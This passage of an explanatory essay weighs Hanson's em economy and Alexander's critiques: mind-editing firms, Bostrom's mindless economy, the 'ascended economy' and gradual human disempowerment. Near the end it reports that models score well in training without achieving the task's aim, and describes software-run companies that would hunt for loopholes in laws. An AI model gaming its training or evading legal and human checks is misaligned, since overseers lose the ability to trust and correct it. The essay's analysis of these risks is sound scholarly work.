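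Hardware is also scarce. Wiblin says the computing power available for AI is tripling every year, which means doubling in less than eight months. That is fast for physical equipment, though the industry started small. But the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year, and the rent for a chip introduced in 2022 rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. The number of Hanson's ems also could grow no faster than the supply of hardware.

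### AI doing AI research

If AI could take over AI research, AI progress might speed up before the wider economy did. By mid-2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to company figures that Wiblin cites. But coding is only one part of AI research, and it takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of it. If AI did a quarter of all the research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, so the later steps in automation would add much more speed than the early ones.

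Those later steps may also be the hardest. AI has improved fastest at tasks such as coding, where a computer can check whether an attempt worked and companies can train models on the result. Wiblin warns that other important parts of AI research are messy and slow, and that AI could take many years longer to get good at them than at software engineering.

In June 2026, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the speed of AI self-improvement was one of the biggest gaps in his thinking. He said nobody knows what happens when a company has far more AI researchers than computers for them to experiment on. Progress might fizzle out, or it might "go vertical".

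### Slow adoption

Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what comes later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a local explosion, expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, so ordinary growth is no evidence against his version.

Even without a catastrophe, growth could lag well behind the technology, because businesses have to reorganise their work and regulators have to give permission. Alexander notes that after personal computers became invaluable for most jobs, they took about twenty years to reach those jobs. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three. AI could speed up its own adoption by handling the setup and teaching staff to use it. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer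 delay, although he thinks it has held back Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

In his most likely scenario, AI reaches that level in 2031 and automates more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. Growth accelerates sharply in the late 2030s and early 2040s. The transition from capable AI to explosive growth would thus take about a decade, the same length Hanson estimated in 2023. The two men now seem to disagree much more about when the transition will start than about how fast it will go.

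## Whether such an economy would keep anything people value

Hanson does not consider the em era a dystopia. Ems would have low incomes, but nobody would go hungry in a virtual world, nearly all ems would have work, and most would be copies of people who like working. He expects many readers to dislike the picture anyway, and he answers them with an argument about value drift, the change over generations in what people or their successors care about.

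### Judging the future by its own standards

Foragers would have hated much about farming life, and farmers would hate much about ours. Hanson expects the change to the em era to be about as large. He advises readers to first see that era as its typical residents would, including what they enjoy, what they take pride in, and what they criticize about us. He concedes that readers who reject the em future may be staying true to their own values.

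In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander agrees that our ancestors would view our era with horror, but it infuriates him when people go on to approve in advance of whatever values come later. He thinks they can do this only because they imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science fiction story about an otherwise ordinary future of starships and plenty in which rape was legal and people regarded objections to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. Alexander gives Hanson credit for describing a future that upsets people who say value drift doesn't bother them. He is less sure that Hanson deserves credit for not being upset, since *Brave New World* also has the low crime, plentiful food and full employment of Hanson's future.

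Alexander's own position is weaker than his criticism. He grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to ems who are happy working eighteen hours a day. He suggests that people can admit their values are provincial and arbitrary and still defend them no matter what. But a slave-owner could have said the same, so people can't use this attitude to decide which values deserve defending.

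The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a better test in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). He points out that almost any being will be glad that the process that created it did not give it different values. If people created creatures that wanted as much suffering as possible, those creatures would be glad too. So he would ask whether the earlier generation would accept the change in values after learning more and thinking it over. Aristotle defended slavery, but if better arguments would have changed his mind, then abolition was a gain even by his standards. This test is awkward for Hanson, who holds that reasoning has had little to do with how values changed. If he is right, people today should expect future values to horrify them even on reflection.

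The residents' view is especially weak evidence in an em economy, because employers choose whom to copy and would not choose people who hated the life. Their view would still matter, because it would show whether ems were miserable. On Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Alexander gave a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to its inhabitants, and a 20% chance that it will also look like utopia to us. The difference includes futures in which entertainment keeps people very happy but important parts of human life are lost.

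Hanson has since become more worried about drift in general, and wrote an essay called *Beware Cultural Drift*. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he explains that people who grow old find their culture has changed even in its deepest values. But he doesn't think AI is a special case. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AI strange aims nobody can predict, and that it will kill everyone to pursue them. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replied that the same reasoning would count equally against any descendants changed by training or natural selection. That is a reasonable objection to an argument from unpredictability, but it doesn't answer Alexander, who claims to know which way the change would go.

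### Editing the workers

Alexander argues that firms would gradually remove much of what people value, such as leisure, love and idle thought. His premises are that firms can edit minds, that competition favours edits that raise output, and that these things often don't raise output.

The first premise comes from Hanson's book, in which he expects firms to use mind tweaks. Alexander compares these small edits to changing the background colour of a web page without knowing how to write one. He expects them to work better than psychiatric drugs because a tweak could act on one small region of the brain and there would be no body to suffer side effects. Researchers could also run controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same em and use a saved version to restore any that died.

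The second premise rests on low wages. Suppose an em's hardware rents for $100 and the em earns $110. If an edit cuts the hardware it needs by 10%, the edited em can work for $99 and keep the same percentage margin, while an unedited em at that wage could not pay its rent. A reader of Overcoming Bias made a similar point in a comment to Hanson, adding that whoever developed such an edit could charge 5% of the wages in licence fees. Those fees would provide plenty of money to look for more edits.

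Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality, perhaps with a switch to turn it back on, since sex takes time and ems don't need it to reproduce. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says he could already suppress a person's sexuality with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil, and he expects ems to suppress theirs almost as soon as the em era begins.

Alexander's next example is stimulants. Doctors limit drugs like Adderall because they can be addictive and harm health, but an employer could confine a simulated dose to the useful parts of an em's brain and reload a backup if anything went wrong. If an em drafting contracts started wondering about philosophy, its employer would raise its dose rather than fire it.

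The last example is wireheading, or direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. Alexander thinks an em that controlled its own reward centre would not need leisure, and an em whose employer controlled its reward centre would be worse off than a slave. Hanson expects little slavery among ems, partly because slaves are less productive than free workers and partly because subsistence wages make free workers cheap. Control over the reward centre would weaken the first reason, since an employer could make a slave want to work.

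### Hanson's defence of work

Hanson mainly disputed the third premise. He argued that people's habits of mind evolved because they helped their ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse those habits than to throw them out. Breaks make workers more productive, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to form.

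Copying weakens the point about breaks, because one em can rest on behalf of many. Hanson writes that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest, so workers need to rest for about a tenth of the day. But Alexander describes a firm that keeps one em on permanent holiday, makes a thousand copies of it every morning, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of holidays, yet 99.9% of the firm's ems are working at any moment.

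Curiosity and social skill are harder to replace. An em that can't notice a flaw in its instructions would be a poor lawyer, however long it could concentrate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already considered part of this defence in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He allowed that play, art and humour might survive because they advertise a mind's abilities, as a peacock's tail advertises its health. But he was sceptical, because uploaded minds don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind and certify what it can do.

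Hanson limited his claim to the early em era and said he could offer no long-term assurances. This concedes a lot, because a typical em would experience that era as a thousand years or more, and firms would be searching for better edits throughout. Hanson is probably right about the first copies, and Alexander about the later ones.

Hanson also thought Alexander was wrong to see so little value in work. He pointed out that Alexander had a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still found time to write long essays, which made him the sort of person an em economy would copy, "pretty much just as he is". Most of the people we admire are workaholics, so Hanson couldn't see why devoted ems would lead worthless lives. This is a good answer to anyone who values only leisure, but Alexander's complaint was mostly about who controls the worker's attention. Unlike a surgeon absorbed in an operation, the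 em with the rising dose can't care about whom the work helps or decide one day to stop.

### A Disneyland with no children

Alexander's edited ems might at least be conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a bleaker society, which he called "a Disneyland with no children". It would be full of structures more intelligent than anything alive today, but would contain no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally.

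Alexander's 2016 review does not use the phrase, but he had quoted it in a July 2014 post, *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, while discussing a future like Hanson's. He already believed that competition between editable minds would remove love, family, art and hobbies. He thought Bostrom had gone further by worrying that consciousness itself might not be useful enough to survive.

Bostrom called this an "uninhabited society" in a 2004 paper and explained how it could happen. Uploaded people start by buying arithmetic from a specialist module instead of doing it themselves. Then they hire a language module, and later one to make decisions about their lives. Some insist on doing their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, but more efficient competitors gradually displace them. In the end the economy consists of modules trading with each other, and there may be no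 whole mind left. People generally assume that a corporation has no feelings of its own, however complex it is, and the same might be true of these networks.

Bostrom admits that the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind, if the modules have to fit each other closely. He sees no good reason to count on it, because human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. He also describes a second outcome, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in which the workers are conscious but do nothing except repetitive drudgery, as Alexander's drugged ems do. He presented both outcomes to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, not as predictions.

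Whether consciousness would disappear depends on what it does, which nobody knows. Competition would preserve it if it comes with the kind of thinking that makes a mind useful, but could remove it without any customer noticing if it is separate and uses extra resources. In his 2014 post, which he warned readers descended into "total crackpottery", Alexander offered an odd hope that patterns in the activity of a mindless economy might begin to copy themselves and evolve, as life did from chemistry, until some of them could think.

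### The battery company

In the 2016 review, Alexander extends the argument from minds to firms. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer. The company then replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with software. Each replacement increases profit. Algorithm-run banks then replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between factories. If every company did the same, the economy could go on opening mines and building robots, and perhaps conquer other planets, with no people in it.

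Alexander uses the term "ascended economy" for an economy that keeps growing without serving any human purpose. He got the idea from reading the philosopher Nick Land but, unlike Land, he considers it a dystopia. He sees an em economy that makes full use of mind tweaks as almost the same thing.

Even in the review, Alexander allowed that the ascended economy might be morally neutral if nothing in it is conscious, or if everything in it is permanently content. Ordinary humans could live off their investments in enclaves, rather like the Amish, at least for a while. He thought this would be only slightly worse than a future with friendly AI.

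Many readers questioned the idea, and Alexander gave up much of it in his follow-up post, *Ascended Economy?*. He reasoned that the first companies have to sell to people, and that later ones sell to people or to companies that do. The ultimate shareholders are also human, he wrote, although he added "is this right?" in brackets. He concluded that people would drop out of the economy only by accident. For example, one company might sell mining robots for steel while another sold steel for mining robots, and the two could trade forever without serving anyone. But nobody would have a reason to set up such a loop.

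*Ascended Economy?* also shifts the danger to companies run by software, which would maximise their share prices with no scruples beyond those their programmers had managed to specify, and would look for loopholes in any law that got in their way. Regulating companies would become the same problem as giving AI good goals. Alexander did not expect this future either, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

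### How human AI has turned out

The review predicted AI that would be "totally inhuman", but language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and companies then train them towards a chosen character. In one method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model grades answers against written principles and training reinforces the answers that score well. Ten years after the review, Alexander described the models as "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting". He noted that they already seem to know the full complexity of human values, which people had once feared nobody could teach a machine. Training that changes one aspect of a model's behaviour can also make its behaviour better or worse in general.

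But he also noted that many models get high marks in training without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Some still fail in strange ways, such as talking about goblins far too often. So he was mostly wrong about how AI would behave towards people, and his prediction about what it would do with real power remains unresolved.

Hanson did somewhat better. According to Carlsmith, Hanson expected AI to think and act roughly like people because it would have to fit into jobs designed for them. Carlsmith objects that AI could fit into the human economy without sharing human values, and the cheating gives this objection some support.

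Competition has so far pushed AI toward friendliness, the opposite direction from Alexander's ems. An essay by Maarten Boudry, quoted in a comment on a forum copy of Hanson's 2025 post, compares AI to dogs. Breeders select against aggression, and companies rush to correct a chatbot that harms its users, because customers want both dogs and chatbots to be friendly. This pressure depends on the customers being people, and a battery company buying software to run its factory has little reason to pay for friendliness. A friendly manner also doesn't settle Bostrom's worry, since a model trained on human writing would sound like a person whether or not it had any experiences.

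### Firms without people

Alexander said in 2016 that the economy needed humans only as labourers, investors and consumers, and that they were already becoming less important as investors and consumers. Ten years later, people still fill all three roles. AI can do only part of most jobs. Algorithms handle much of the trading in shares, but mostly with money that belongs to people, directly or through pension funds. Companies buy a lot from each other, as he said, but much of what they buy is used to make goods for households, whose spending makes up about two-thirds of US output.

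Firms with nobody in charge have made little progress. Alexander's example was the DAO, a fund on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum that had no managers and invested according to its members' votes. Within weeks of his post, an attacker drained about a third of its money, and the people behind Ethereum then changed the network's records to return it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, the A-corp. It considers the objection that A-corps would speed up people's loss of power, and answers that people would still have the vote and could regulate AI and redistribute its profits.

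Jan Kulveit and his co-authors make that objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing it. As AI replaces workers, officials and artists, institutions no longer need people and gradually stop serving them. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. *Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a conference version of the argument, adds that losses in the economy, culture and politics could reinforce each other until they were effectively irreversible.

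In his follow-up, Alexander could find no reason why anyone would build an economy without people. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how one could arise without anyone wanting it. It quotes a scenario from the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies because the deals close faster. Eventually the automated industries can sustain each other. People could also remain the shareholders on paper and still have no say, just as the king has very little control over how the British government spends the taxes collected in his name.

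Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and guesses that such risks are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, so handing decisions to AI that shared our aims might be an improvement, and that people could respond to problems as they emerged. Much depends on whose aims the AI shares. If a government's AI serves the institution rather than the citizens, it could work as intended and still leave the citizens powerless.

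Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, as if people would watch themselves lose power without organising against it. The battery company example has the same flaw, since everyone the company dismisses leaves without resisting. English kings resisted losing their power, and one was executed. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people act on what they think is coming. Such conflict would make a gradual, unopposed loss of human power less likely, though it could also lead to something worse.
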